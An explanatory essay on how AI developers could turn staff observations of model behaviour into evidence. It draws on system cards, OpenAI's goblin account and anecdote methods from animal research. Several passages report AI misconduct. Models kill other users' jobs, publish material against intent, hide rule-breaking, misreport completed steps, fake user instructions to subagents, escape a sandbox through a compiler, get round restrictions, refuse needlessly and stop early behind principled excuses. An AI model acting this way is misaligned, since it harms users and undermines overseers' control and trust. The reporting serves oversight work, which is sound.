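# Turning staff observations of AI model behaviour into evidence

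## Staff observations and the claims they could support

A staff observation is something that an employee of an AI developer notices about a model while using it, outside any planned test. Developers give new models to their employees before release, often for weeks, for ordinary work such as writing and reviewing code, running experiments, drafting documents and asking for advice. This is called internal use, or pilot use by some developers. Employees notice, for example, that the model writes too densely, is funnier than the last one, or continues with a task when it should stop and ask. Developers publish some of these observations in the system card, the document released with a model to report its tests and known behaviour, but much of what employees notice stays in the company's chat channels.

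Staff observations come from real work, which planned tests can only imitate. But nobody decided beforehand what to look for or counted the times when nothing odd happened, and staff usually knew which model they were using. How much this matters depends on the claim someone wants to support.

A session is one continuous piece of work or conversation with a model, and a transcript is its written record. A snapshot is one saved version of a model from a particular point in training. Employees may use several snapshots in turn under a single name, so two people who disagree about a model may have used different ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that the company gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, may contain an example. It lists dense, jargon-filled writing among complaints about earlier versions that had largely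 been resolved in the final one, but its summary of staff discussions describes dense writing as the model's default. Both statements may be true of the snapshots they came from, but a reader cannot check this.

### What a day of testing missed

The Mythos Preview card also shows why internal use is worth watching. Before this model, Anthropic had opened a new snapshot to staff once its evaluations during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview had become so much more capable in training that, for 24 hours, the company let only a small group test the first usable version and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model carries out commands on a computer.

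Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. One was an automated behavioural audit, in which one model probed the model under study in many simulated sessions and another scored its behaviour. Another replayed a week of real coding prompts from staff. Security specialists also tested whether the model would help steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it refused even under pressure.

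The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that the model consistently pursued but its developers did not want. It recommended going ahead, though it recorded some faults, including the model's tendency to claim it had carried out steps when it had not. Wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

The most concerning behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier snapshots of the model. Typically the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases it seemed to hide that it had done so. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation job, it ended every similar job that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. On another occasion it published internal technical material against its user's intent. Anthropic wrote that it had not known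 how risky these versions were when it first deployed them to staff.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the miss. First, the automated auditor has trouble simulating very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need many transcripts to find one. Second, only a small group had access to the model, which limited the variety of situations it was used in. Third, a 24-hour limit pushed the team towards the most blatant failures.

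If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, that chance is about 20% in the 2,300 sessions of the full automated audit of Mythos Preview, and about 86% in 20,000 sessions of ordinary work. The comparison is rough, because auditors write scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, which raises *p*, but cannot reproduce the long sessions in which these incidents arose, which lowers it. Running more simulations will not always help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two later configurations of one model, mentions behaviours too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and treats this as an inherent limit of behavioural evaluation.

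Automated monitoring of internal use also contributed to these findings, and it produced most of the rates that Anthropic published for that use. For instance, attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). The clearest theme in staff reports about the final version was a milder form of the same fault, in which the model persisted with tasks when an obstacle should have made it wait for a human. Anthropic's account of the incidents does not separate those that a person noticed first from those that the monitoring found. The episode therefore strongly supports examining internal use, but gives weaker support for relying on casual remarks to do it.

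### One remark, five claims

The example that runs through the following sections is a much more innocent remark about the same model. In the card's Impressions section, a qualitative portrait based on staff experience, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview tends to wind down conversations, or to try for the last word, earlier than the user expects. In short, it "winds down conversations too early". Someone who hears this could take it to mean any of five things:

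1. In at least one session, the model tried to close the conversation before the user was done.
2. It does this in some particular share of sessions.
3. It does this more often than an older model.
4. It has a lasting tendency to do this, whatever the topic and whoever the user.
5. Some particular cause, such as a reward for brief answers in training, makes it do this.

We can put numbers on these with an imaginary lab, whose figures are all invented, here and later. Its employees have had 20,000 sessions with a new model and filed 300 reports about it. In 30 of those reports, employees complain that the model winds down early.

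One authentic transcript is enough to establish that a model showed a behaviour once. The lab has to know that the text is genuine and complete, and which snapshot produced it. It also has to check that the transcript contains the behaviour in question. In the transcript that Anthropic printed with the remark, the user had already pointed out the model's difficulty with endings. The model then broke off a reply in mid-sentence and, when the user asked, said it had done so on purpose. This shows that the model once joked about the difficulty, not that it closed an ordinary conversation too soon, though examples of that may well exist.

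Even an authentic transcript cannot establish any of the other claims, because each of them is about more than one session. A rate needs as its denominator the number of sessions in which the behaviour could have appeared. The lab's 30 complaints are 10% of its reports and 0.15% of its sessions, but neither figure is the rate, since employees do not report every case they meet and may report some that others would dispute. To estimate the rate, the lab would have to read a random sample of all sessions, including those nobody complained about. If it read 300 and found early winding down in 30, it could estimate that the behaviour occurs in 10% of sessions, whereas the earlier 10% was only the share of reports that complained of it.

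The choice of denominator can change a rate a good deal. Anthropic reports that earlier snapshots tried to conceal a broken rule in fewer than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, a ceiling ten times lower. The two figures are compatible because they count different things, and the company adds that the rate may be higher in other kinds of use. In the imaginary lab, a session in which someone asks for one fact and leaves gives the model no chance to wind down early. If many of the 20,000 sessions are like that, the rate over all sessions will understate how often the behaviour occurs in long conversations.

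A count also depends on who does the reading. Reliability is how far independent readers, or repeated measurements, give the same result. Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is said to capture. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of Mythos Preview, and 55% ended in circular talk about being unable to conclude. The card presents this as the same pattern as early winding down. Readers would probably agree on which conversations ended that way, so the count may be quite reliable. But its validity for the staff remark is doubtful, because the conversations ran for a fixed number of turns and there was no human user with something left to say.

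Many claims that a new model differs from an old one rest on impressions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. To support such a claim with a count, the lab needs to define the behaviour the same way for both models and count it on similar work. Where possible, it also needs to blind observers, which means withholding facts that could sway their judgement, such as which model wrote a reply. Otherwise, an employee who has heard that the new model is abrupt is likely to judge its endings abrupt.

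Even a sound count can mislead if the models were used under different conditions. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic noted that the model might be slightly more prone than Mythos 5 to distort what a user wanted when passing instructions to subagents, the helper models that it directs. It warned that its own changes to safeguards and subagent instructions might explain the difference. The imaginary lab would have the same problem if its staff had used the old model mostly for code and the new one mostly for long discussions.

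A character trait is a lasting tendency rather than a single act, so a trait claim needs evidence from varied conditions. Suppose all 30 sampled sessions came from one team, whose standing instructions told the model to be brief. The rate of 10% would still be correct for the lab as a whole, but it would be better evidence about that team's instructions than about the model. Anthropic acknowledges that even confident statements in its Impressions section reflect "a particular context and interlocutor" and might not hold elsewhere.

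Claims about cause are even harder to support. The most direct evidence comes from changing the suspected cause, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Asking the model to explain its behaviour is no substitute. In the printed transcript, Mythos Preview described a pressure towards the full stop, but Anthropic warns that the model is prone to overly crisp stories about its own behaviour. Developers do not always find a cause even with full access to the training process. Anthropic searched the training of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, for the source of the biased reasoning it had displayed in a cybersecurity incident, but could not identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had declined across its models over time and had a hypothesis about why.

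### A remark that went most of the way

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a staff remark through most of these stages. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that its tone was oddly familiar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. At that point the researcher knew only that the words had appeared. Counting them then supported a comparison with usage before the launch, which showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A percentage rise does not show how common a word is, and OpenAI did not find the prevalence of "goblin" especially alarming.

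The creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit had spread beyond the personality that encouraged it, although these figures alone make it look like the effect of one set of instructions rather than a trait of the model. OpenAI tracked the habit over training and found that it had grown by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions.

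To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI concluded that the habit had started with this reward and that later training had spread it. This explanation fits the evidence well, but training a comparable model without the reward and counting the creature words again would be a more decisive test. GPT-5.5 could not provide this test because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they started testing it in Codex, the company's coding tool.

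OpenAI had an easier job than the imaginary lab would have, because a program can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers without any dispute over whether it is there. The imaginary lab would have to judge whether a conversation ended too early. That depends on what the user still wanted, which the transcript may not show.

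## How system cards report what staff noticed

Readers outside Anthropic have little more than the system card by which to judge the remark about early endings. Anthropic reported staff observations in two parts of the Mythos Preview card and gave them a different standing in each. The alignment assessment includes a page of "casual reports" from internal use under the heading "Primary behavioral evidence". The Impressions section fills about twenty pages near the end, and Anthropic tells readers to treat the observations there as "illustrative" rather than as evidence for or against the formal tests. The remark about early endings appears only in Impressions.

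### What the Impressions section contains

Anthropic first wrote such a section for Mythos Preview because the model's release was restricted. People usually learn what a new model is like by talking to it and sharing its more memorable replies. Few people outside the company could do that with Mythos Preview, so the public would rely much more on the card to learn about it. Anthropic also holds that every model has its own character, parts of which formal evaluations tend to miss.

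The contributors were employees in various roles who had been testing the model over the preceding weeks. Anthropic does not say how many there were. They supplied outputs they found revealing, amusing or otherwise interesting. This suits a portrait of the model but is a poor way to find out how it usually behaves, because they were unlikely to submit unremarkable examples, such as a conversation that ended at the right moment.

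Staff experience appears most directly in the passages on chat and software engineering. In conversations where nobody was trying to provoke bad behaviour, employees found the model's personal advice as good as a trusted friend's. When a user sent an emotional message, it tended to acknowledge the feeling and ask what kind of support they wanted, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to numbered advice under bold headings.

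The engineering passage is more informative because Anthropic often says who was speaking and what they were doing. Early testers could leave the model to work on a task for many hours, but some people who worked with it interactively found it too slow. Several engineers said the bottleneck was now their own ability to check its work. In reliability engineering, the job of keeping production systems running, the model frequently mistook correlation for causation, and its reviews of past incidents usually settled on a single root cause. Anthropic staff could test that last observation by counting how many of the reviews name only one cause.

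Other parts of the section are small planned studies. In one, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and three older models what they thought of the constitution, the document that sets out how Claude models should behave, and sampled 25 answers per condition. When asked directly, Mythos Preview endorsed the document in the first sentence of all 25 answers. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. The section also covers conversations between two copies of Mythos Preview, its replies to a user who only types "hi", and its summary of what staff had written about it on Slack, the company's messaging system.

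The remark about early endings appears in both that summary and the passage on chat, but the two may not be independent evidence. Whoever wrote the chat passage may have taken part in the same Slack discussions, or read them, so both versions could come from the same few employees.

The section closes with anecdotes, including puns and Slack quotations that Anthropic introduces as favourites. The day after publication, the company removed a quotation from this part because Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, had written it. It did not explain the mistake. The Slack quotations came from a bot that stayed in the channel while the model behind it changed, and in one of them the bot comments on its move to a new snapshot. With that setup, people can easily lose track of which model wrote what. The removed quotation had also passed as typical of Mythos Preview for a day, so a hand-picked example may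 reveal less about a model's distinctive character than it seems to.

Anthropic's warning that all this is merely illustrative is too sweeping. A single authentic transcript can refute a claim that a model never does something, even if a formal test supports that claim. The 25 answers about the constitution are evidence of how the model answers that question. Anthropic also uses some impressions to support other findings, noting that what staff saw in emotional conversations matched a clinical psychiatrist's assessment of the model. The warning fits best where the section describes general habits, such as early endings, without a count or a transcript of an ordinary case.

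### Words in place of numbers

In the casual reports, Anthropic describes frequency almost entirely in words. Persistence in the face of obstacles was the "clearest theme" in feedback on the final model. Concerns about dense writing in earlier versions were "frequent". Anthropic uses "scattered" for good recoveries from subagents' mistakes, needless refusals of research tasks, references to requests or data that did not exist, and apparent "context anxiety", in which the model puts too much effort into documenting its state as it nears the limit of the text it can handle at once.

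These words describe the reports, and only indirectly the model. A theme can be clear because many employees mention it, because a few describe it in the same terms, or because it is alarming and memorable. "Scattered" might mean that there were few reports, or that they came from teams with no contact with each other, which would make them more convincing.

In the imaginary lab, 30 of the 300 reports contain complaints about early winding down. Suppose no other complaint came up more than ten times. The lab could then fairly call early winding down its clearest theme. If 90 reports had contained complaints about dense writing, the lab might have called the same 30 "scattered". A reader couldn't tell from either phrase whether the 30 reports came from 30 employees or from three who were especially annoyed.

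The next page of the card, on automated monitoring of internal use, is more precise. Anthropic uses "rare" for behaviours seen in less than 0.01% of completions, and "very rare" mostly for those seen in less than 0.0002%. In the later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses "very rare" with a ceiling of 0.001%, five times as high. The meaning still changes between cards, but readers can see the change because Anthropic gives the numbers.

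The following table sets out what a reader of the Mythos Preview card can learn about each kind of report.

| | Casual reports | Impressions section | Automated monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who contributed | No number | "A variety of roles", no number | Does not depend on volunteers |
| Amount of use examined | No figure | Figures for some planned studies only | Upper limits on the share of completions, but no total |
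| Snapshot | "Final" or "earlier versions" | Rarely stated | Final or earlier versions |
| Choice of examples | No transcripts printed | Staff supplied outputs they found interesting; no account of who made the final choice | The monitoring flagged the cases; no account of why these were printed |

The split between final and earlier versions helps only a little. Internal use began six weeks before the card came out, and Anthropic does not say how many snapshots employees used in that time, or how many people were still using the model by the end. If fewer employees tried the final version, complaints about it would fall even if the model had not improved.

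A report of no incidents is also hard to interpret without the number of sessions. Anthropic states that small-scale use by outside partners brought no reports of serious alignment incidents. If "small-scale" meant 100 sessions, an invented figure, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would have had about a 90% chance of not appearing. With 10,000 sessions, the absence of reports would be strong evidence that the behaviour was rarer than once in 1,000 sessions, provided that partners noticed and reported such incidents.

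### Staff reports in later cards

Casual reports were not new with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already given an earlier card a section on internal pilot use. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which followed Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the heading "Casual reports" and listed five themes in feedback from staff and outside testers:

- overconfidence and argumentativeness about facts
- excessive hesitation and early stopping
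- bad tone in refusals, and occasional needless ones
- mild sycophancy, meaning that the model flatters or agrees with the user too readily
- deleting files when the need for it was debatable

The hesitation took the form of unnecessary questions or, in what Anthropic called "a strange recurring issue", telling the user to go to bed. An employee who had complained about Mythos Preview's endings might recognise this, but it could easily be a different habit, since looking for a neat last word is different from advising the user to rest. Anthropic gave no transcript or definition of the theme, so a reader cannot tell whether one fault persisted across two models or two different faults look alike.

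Unlike the Mythos Preview card, this list doesn't identify a "clearest theme", so it lacks even a rough ranking. Anthropic adds that some of the feedback disagreed with its own measurements, but doesn't say which. Overconfidence may be an example, since users complained of it while a dedicated evaluation showed a tenfold reduction from Opus 4.7. Both could be accurate, because the model may have been much less overconfident than Opus 4.7 but still enough to annoy people, or the evaluation may have covered a different kind of overconfidence. Anthropic concluded that nothing in the feedback importantly contradicted its pre-deployment evaluations, but readers can't check this conclusion without knowing where the two disagreed.

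For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the heading to "Informal reports" and repeated these caveats almost word for word. It also dropped the heading "Primary behavioral evidence", under which the two previous cards described here had placed the reports. But it improved the section by listing the themes from staff and from outside testers separately. Staff mentioned preachiness, needless refusals, excessive hedging, and a cooler tone than Sonnet 4.6 in personal conversations, among other things. Outside testers broadly agreed about the refusals and the coolness, and also reported occasional hallucinations and overeager workarounds.

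This agreement is some evidence that the model's tone is cool. If the outside testers had not seen the employees' comments in the company's Slack channels, they could not have got the idea from them. How strong the evidence is depends on how many testers there were and whether Anthropic had asked them about tone, neither of which the card gives. Anthropic warns that its automated monitoring was less informative than usual because it used Sonnet 5 little outside evaluations. The same caution applies to staff reports, since employees can notice only what happens when they use the model.

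Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card of September 2026 still had the heading "Reports from pilot use" but no longer summarised staff feedback under it. The section instead contains findings from automated monitoring and one incident from an outside tester. In one case caught by the monitoring, a subagent had refused to act on a code review without a direct order from the user, who had typed only "post". Fable 5.1 tried to start a new subagent with instructions written as though they came from the user, including a claim that the user had personally written the review. An automated safeguard blocked the command. The employee using the model could easily have missed this, because it happened between the model and its subagents.

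Anthropic documents the tester's single incident better than any theme in the casual reports. The tester had put the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from other systems, but allowed it to send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The tester then searched earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation. Anthropic also explains that the comparison cannot extend to Opus 5 because the tester had fixed the flaw before running that model.

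Reports like these are suited to identifying rule-breaking, but they are unlikely to reveal that a model has a cold tone or ends conversations too soon unless somebody has set the monitoring to look for it. The Fable 5.1 card has no Impressions section either. This fits Anthropic's original reason for writing one, since Fable 5.1 is on general release and the public can form its own impressions. But the public can do so only after release, and usually without the earlier snapshots that staff used.

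One card does not establish a trend away from staff reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November 2026 card for Fable 5.2, has a heading for the card's section on behaviour during pilot use. The newer card therefore still covers the subject, although the Fable 5.1 card shows that such a section need not contain anything staff said.

Some findings from internal use now appear outside system cards altogether. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) belongs to an effort to publish standalone reports more often. It covers four kinds of action by Claude models:

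- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have, both because the organisations asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems involved. Readers learn of such incidents sooner this way, but have less information to check the account against. A complaint about how a model ends its conversations would not obviously belong in a report of this kind.

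OpenAI also used a separate article for its account of the goblins. It gives the origin of the remark and the counting method, both of which Anthropic's casual reports lack. But one article does not show whether OpenAI's system cards regularly include staff impressions, or support a comparison with Google DeepMind.

### A model that compares the draft with the discussion

Readers cannot see the internal discussions behind a card, but Anthropic has published the opinion of a model that had access to many of them. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section, access to many Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment, and the ability to send subagents to review material. Anthropic asked it whether the draft materially misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. It told Mythos 5 to allow for omissions that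 protected competitive secrets, avoided drawing attention to ways to misuse the model, or concerned claims the company could not yet substantiate.

Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and unusually candid, and said the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations concerned "selection rather than accuracy". Staff had internally grouped the outside tester's incident with two similar observations, which the card covered only in aggregate. The draft also omitted a borderline result from the automated behavioural audit and listed only some of the audit's blind spots.

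Anthropic agreed with the review's broad conclusions and printed a reply. It said it could not freely describe the two other observations without permission from third parties, and that it considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported. It said it had left out the audit result because the difference was within measurement noise. For the blind spots, it cited the difficulty of auditing very rare behaviours. These are reasonable answers, but only Anthropic and its partners can judge whether the two unreported observations were as mild as it says. Without the review, readers would not have known to ask about these omissions or blind spots.

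The review of the Opus 4.8 card, written by Mythos Preview, bears more directly on staff remarks. Mythos Preview pointed to a pattern that had been prominent in internal discussion, in which the new model stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation. Interpretability work had reportedly suggested that the model was aware of taking a shortcut, and Mythos Preview wanted the card to connect this evidence more explicitly with the pilot feedback. In the list of themes that Anthropic published, early stopping is still a brief entry with no such connection. The list therefore presents an observation that had apparently worried people inside the company in much the same way as the complaint about telling users to go to bed.

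The reviewer is not fully independent because it comes from the same developer, which also chooses what it can read and what it should excuse. Anthropic found that, without further instructions, a reviewer would look up its review of the Opus 4.7 card and write a very similar one, so the company now asks it to avoid earlier reviews.

The reviewing model revised its review of the Sonnet 5 card before publication, after a brief conversation with a human about what the section was meant to cover. According to Anthropic, the model had first raised a minor concern that the draft omitted two regressions in how Sonnet 5 handled suicidal users, a subject the company treats as outside the section's scope. It had also reported concerns about leaks of confidential information, but after investigating further, it concluded that these had not increased overall. Anthropic disclosed both changes, so readers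 can judge them. In principle, though, a company could continue such a conversation until it liked the answer.

The practice has spread beyond system cards to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which also contains a review by Claude. Such a review can catch a draft that departs from what staff wrote, for example by leaving out a complaint, copying a figure wrongly or softening the language. In the Sonnet 5 draft, the reviewer found one passage that was gentler than the internal version, but attributed this to normal discretion. A review cannot correct a mistaken belief that everyone in the channels shares, and outsiders cannot repeat the review because the channels are private.

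It also cannot find behaviour that nobody wrote down. In the imaginary lab, a reviewing model could count the 30 reports of early winding down and flag the error if the draft called them isolated. But if the behaviour occurred in 10% of 20,000 sessions, nearly all of those roughly 2,000 cases would be missing from the discussions the model can search.

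## Recording an observation so that others can check it

Colleagues may not be able to use an observation even if an employee writes it down. For example, nobody else can check one of the imaginary lab's 30 complaints if it just reads "it wanted to leave". If the employee had instead written "it replied with a closing summary after the user's third question", a colleague could open the transcript and see whether the summary is there.

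"The model ended its reply with a summary" describes an act, while "it wanted to leave" interprets one. The interpretation could be right, but the same reply could have come from a standing instruction to be brief, a user message that sounded like a goodbye, or a habit of ending every answer with a summary. An observer who writes down only the motive leaves out details that would help a colleague choose between these explanations.

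### Describing before explaining

Biologists disagreed about how to describe an 11-second video of an Atlantic puffin. Fayet and colleagues wrote that the bird picked up a stick and used it to scratch its chest, and they presented the video, along with one other sighting, as evidence of tool use in a seabird. Critics who watched the same video wrote that the bird had accidentally touched its plumage with the stick. Sándor and Miklósi (2020), in *How to Report Anecdotal Observations?*, object that the original report named the movement by its supposed function without defining what scratching looks like. They prefer the critics' wording because it is more descriptive, though "accidentally" is also a guess about the bird's purpose. A plainer description would be "the stick touched the breast feathers and the head moved from side to side".

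Other people can compare a plain record with more footage, as Sándor and Miklósi did. From more than 40 videos of various birds, they found that scratching usually consists of very fast, repeated movements that press on a particular part of the body. They then went frame by frame through seven videos of puffins scratching or preening and seven of puffins shaking their heads. The disputed movement looked more like head-shaking. Anyone who doubts the comparison can repeat it, though it doesn't settle what the bird was doing.

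Descriptions of a model's replies also vary in how much they interpret. Calling a reply a "closing summary" is partly interpretation, because a summary closes a conversation only if someone means it or takes it that way. The plainest description would be that the reply restated three earlier answers, asked no questions and wished the user luck. An observer who attaches the transcript does not always need to be that plain, since colleagues who dispute the label can read the reply themselves.

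The observer should still record their interpretation, on a separate line. Colleagues can at least learn from a note such as "It wanted to leave" why the reply stood out among hundreds of others and what they might look for next.

### The critical incident technique

Flanagan (1954), in *The critical incident technique*, set out a procedure for collecting accounts of this kind. John Flanagan, an American psychologist, had developed it during the Second World War in a US Army Air Forces programme that selected and classified aircrews, and later used it widely in industry. Observers report particular events in which someone's behaviour clearly helped or hindered the purpose of an activity, and researchers then sort the reports. In the imaginary lab, the steps might go like this:

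1. The lab states the aim of the activity, since behaviour can help or hinder only in relation to some aim. Here the aim might be that users get what they came for and decide for themselves when to stop.
2. It decides who will observe, in which situations, and what counts as an incident. One rule might be that the model sums up the whole conversation or says goodbye while the user still has something to ask. Helpful incidents count too, so employees would also report endings that came at just the right moment.
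3. Employees report incidents promptly, while they remember the details. They can do this on a form or in an interview, where the interviewer can ask about anything they left out.
4. Someone groups similar incidents into categories, after deciding what the categories are for. A team trying to correct the behaviour might sort incidents by what came just before the ending, and a team writing advice for users might sort them by type of conversation.
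5. The lab interprets the categories and reports them, along with the choices it made about observers and situations.

Casual reporting has no rule about what counts, so each employee decides whether an abrupt ending is worth mentioning, and two people who saw the same one may decide differently. Even a rough rule reduces this problem, but the lab will need fuller definitions before anyone codes transcripts.

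Flanagan limited the method to outstandingly effective or ineffective behaviour. He argued, in a passage quoted in the University of Warwick's *Critical Incidents* (2013), that people identify extreme incidents more accurately than behaviour closer to the average. The method suits an event such as Mythos Preview ending other users' evaluation jobs. It suits early winding down less well, because many cases are probably mild, such as a "good luck" that comes one question too soon. The method could give the lab clear examples of early winding down and a list of its forms, but employees would miss many of the mild cases.

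### Collecting records of deception in primates

In the 1980s, primate researchers were in much the same position as AI company staff today. Many had seen an animal do something that looked like deceit and had discussed it with each other, but they seldom published it because each had only a few cases. In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) put the cases together to see whether they formed a pattern.

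Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, asking for records of deception that fitted a definition. The animal had to use an act from its normal repertoire, rarely and outside the usual context, in a way that was likely to mislead a familiar individual and benefit the animal itself. Whiten and Byrne kept all 75 records that they received, including doubtful ones, and added a few from published work. They also noted replies from people who had seen no deception.

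They sorted the records by what the act achieved, into five classes with 13 subclasses:

- Concealment. A female baboon took 20 minutes to shift about two metres to a place behind a rock, where she groomed a young male out of the leader's sight.
- Distraction. A baboon that others were chasing stopped and stared at the horizon as if it had seen a predator, and the chase ended.
- Creating an image. A chimpanzee that had hurt his hand in a fight limped for nearly a week, but only when his rival could see him.
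- Using a third animal as a tool. A young baboon screamed as though a feeding female had attacked it, and an adult male drove her off her food.
- Deflection onto a victim. A young macaque, when a higher-ranking male came close, turned on a female nearby, and the older male joined the chase.

This system let Whiten and Byrne classify an act without first deciding what the animal had in mind. They treated that as a separate question and concluded that they could not answer it from most records. The best records included details relevant to it. Hans Kummer, who watched the grooming baboon from a cliff, noted that the leader could see her tail, back and the crown of her head, but not her face or arms. He also wrote that he doubted this was an accident because she had moved unusually slowly. A reader can use these observations even if they disagree with Kummer's conclusion.

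The lab could likewise sort its 30 complaints first by what each reply did in the conversation, such as summing up, saying goodbye or declining to continue, and consider the reasons later.

### What the critics objected to

The journal printed the article with other researchers' responses, some of which were severe. The psychologist Irwin Bernstein wrote that the plural of "anecdote" is not "data". He argued that if a researcher asked people for dreams about someone who later had an accident, many would reply, but their replies would not show how often such a match happens by chance.

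Whiten and Byrne had partly anticipated this. They proposed working out how often an animal performs the act anyway. If a female baboon grooms a certain male's chin during one minute in every thousand, there is a one in a thousand chance that she happens to be doing so in the minute when it would distract him from a piece of meat. This calculation is sound for a moment chosen in advance, but observers pick out the striking moments afterwards, from months of watching. In the lab's 20,000 sessions, a coincidence with a one in a thousand chance per session would occur about 20 times, enough to fill most of a folder of 30 reports.

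Thomas raised two other problems in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*. An observer can never be sure of having seen everything relevant, so the baboon that stared at the horizon may have seen something, or thought it had. Observers also mix inferences into their descriptions. One observer wrote that female baboons "pretend" to be interested in grooming a mother when they are "really after" her infant. Thomas removed the suggestion of deception by writing only that a female approaches and grooms the mother, then sniffs, touches or holds the infant.

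Whiten and Byrne answered that experimenters can never be sure of having controlled every important variable either. That is fair, but other people can usually repeat an experiment, and nobody could go back to watch the baboon that afternoon. Their reply was stronger on language. Thomas thought even "chase" and "groom" implied an intention, yet he had suggested that the chasing baboons might have been playing "follow the leader". His rule would exclude almost every ordinary verb. An employee would gain little by reporting that the model "emitted text containing a farewell" rather than that it said goodbye.

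Dian Fossey, one of the observers, reported that a low-ranking gorilla built six nests in about 40 minutes, each closer to an infant that interested it, as if to look harmless. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey had watched Fossey build fake nests to get close to gorillas, and suspected that she had read her own trick into the animal's behaviour. Whiten and Byrne replied that she might have learned the trick from a gorilla. Both are possible, and we can't tell from her record which is right, because she didn't note what she already believed.

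Gordon Burghardt, another commentator, reviewed five objections to anecdotes that the psychologist Margaret Washburn had listed in 1908. Three concerned a lack of training or of knowledge about the animal, and he largely set them aside because these observers were so experienced. He thought the other two, affection for the animal and the wish to tell a good story, were still dangers. They are dangers in an AI company too, where people may be proud of a model they helped to build and its funniest replies get shared the most.

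Whiten and Byrne agreed that anecdotes could only be a starting point, and they drew up ten questions for the next round, including how contributors knew that an animal had been fooled, whether the tactic had occurred more than once, whether the animal could have learned it by trial and error, and how many hours they had spent observing the species. Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, used a larger catalogue to compare groups of primates, adjusting for how much people had studied each group. They found disproportionately high levels of deception in baboons and especially chimpanzees. The original survey could not support such a comparison, because 59 of the questionnaires had gone to people working on the group of monkeys that includes baboons and macaques, and only ten to people working on gorillas.

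The catalogue remained useful for decades, but collecting more records did not correct the weaknesses of the individual ones. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, used it to show that deception was more frequent in species that cooperate in more ways. They warned that the records were almost all anecdotal and open to many biases, and called their result initial support rather than an authoritative test.

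### Whether staff observations could meet the same conditions

Bates and Byrne (2007), in *Creative or Created*, set conditions for using anecdotes as data. They were preparing to study African elephants, which are too large and too unlike humans for the usual experiments. Under their conditions, observers must record the event immediately and have experience of both the species and the individual animals. Because a single record is always ambiguous, researchers should analyse anecdotes only when several show the same behaviour in similar circumstances.

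Staff observations can satisfy the need for immediate recording better than field notes can, because the company's systems can save every word of a session as it happens. Nobody has to remember what the model wrote. But if an employee closes the window after an early goodbye, the transcript is the same whether or not they were satisfied, and only a note they write soon afterwards can record the difference.

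Experience is harder to get. Someone who has used a company's models for years knows the "species", but may have known the individual snapshot for only a few days. It is also unclear how much general expertise helps. In *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes*, Sándor, Könnyű and Miklósi (2021) showed 408 people reference clips of puffins scratching and preening, and then the puffin video. Among the 352 who had not come across the case before, professional ornithologists and ethologists (specialists in animal behaviour) did not differ significantly from people without experience in how far they saw grooming, nest-building or a purpose in the bird's movement.

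Sándor and colleagues concluded that their experts were not really experts at this task. The result therefore does not refute Bates and Byrne, who also want familiarity with the individuals. But it is a good reason not to accept an employee's reading of a transcript merely because they have used many models.

The lab has enough complaints to meet the requirement for repeated records, as long as they describe similar circumstances and come from people who had not read each other's remarks. Casual reports like those in system cards rarely include the circumstances or whether the person had read other people's remarks.

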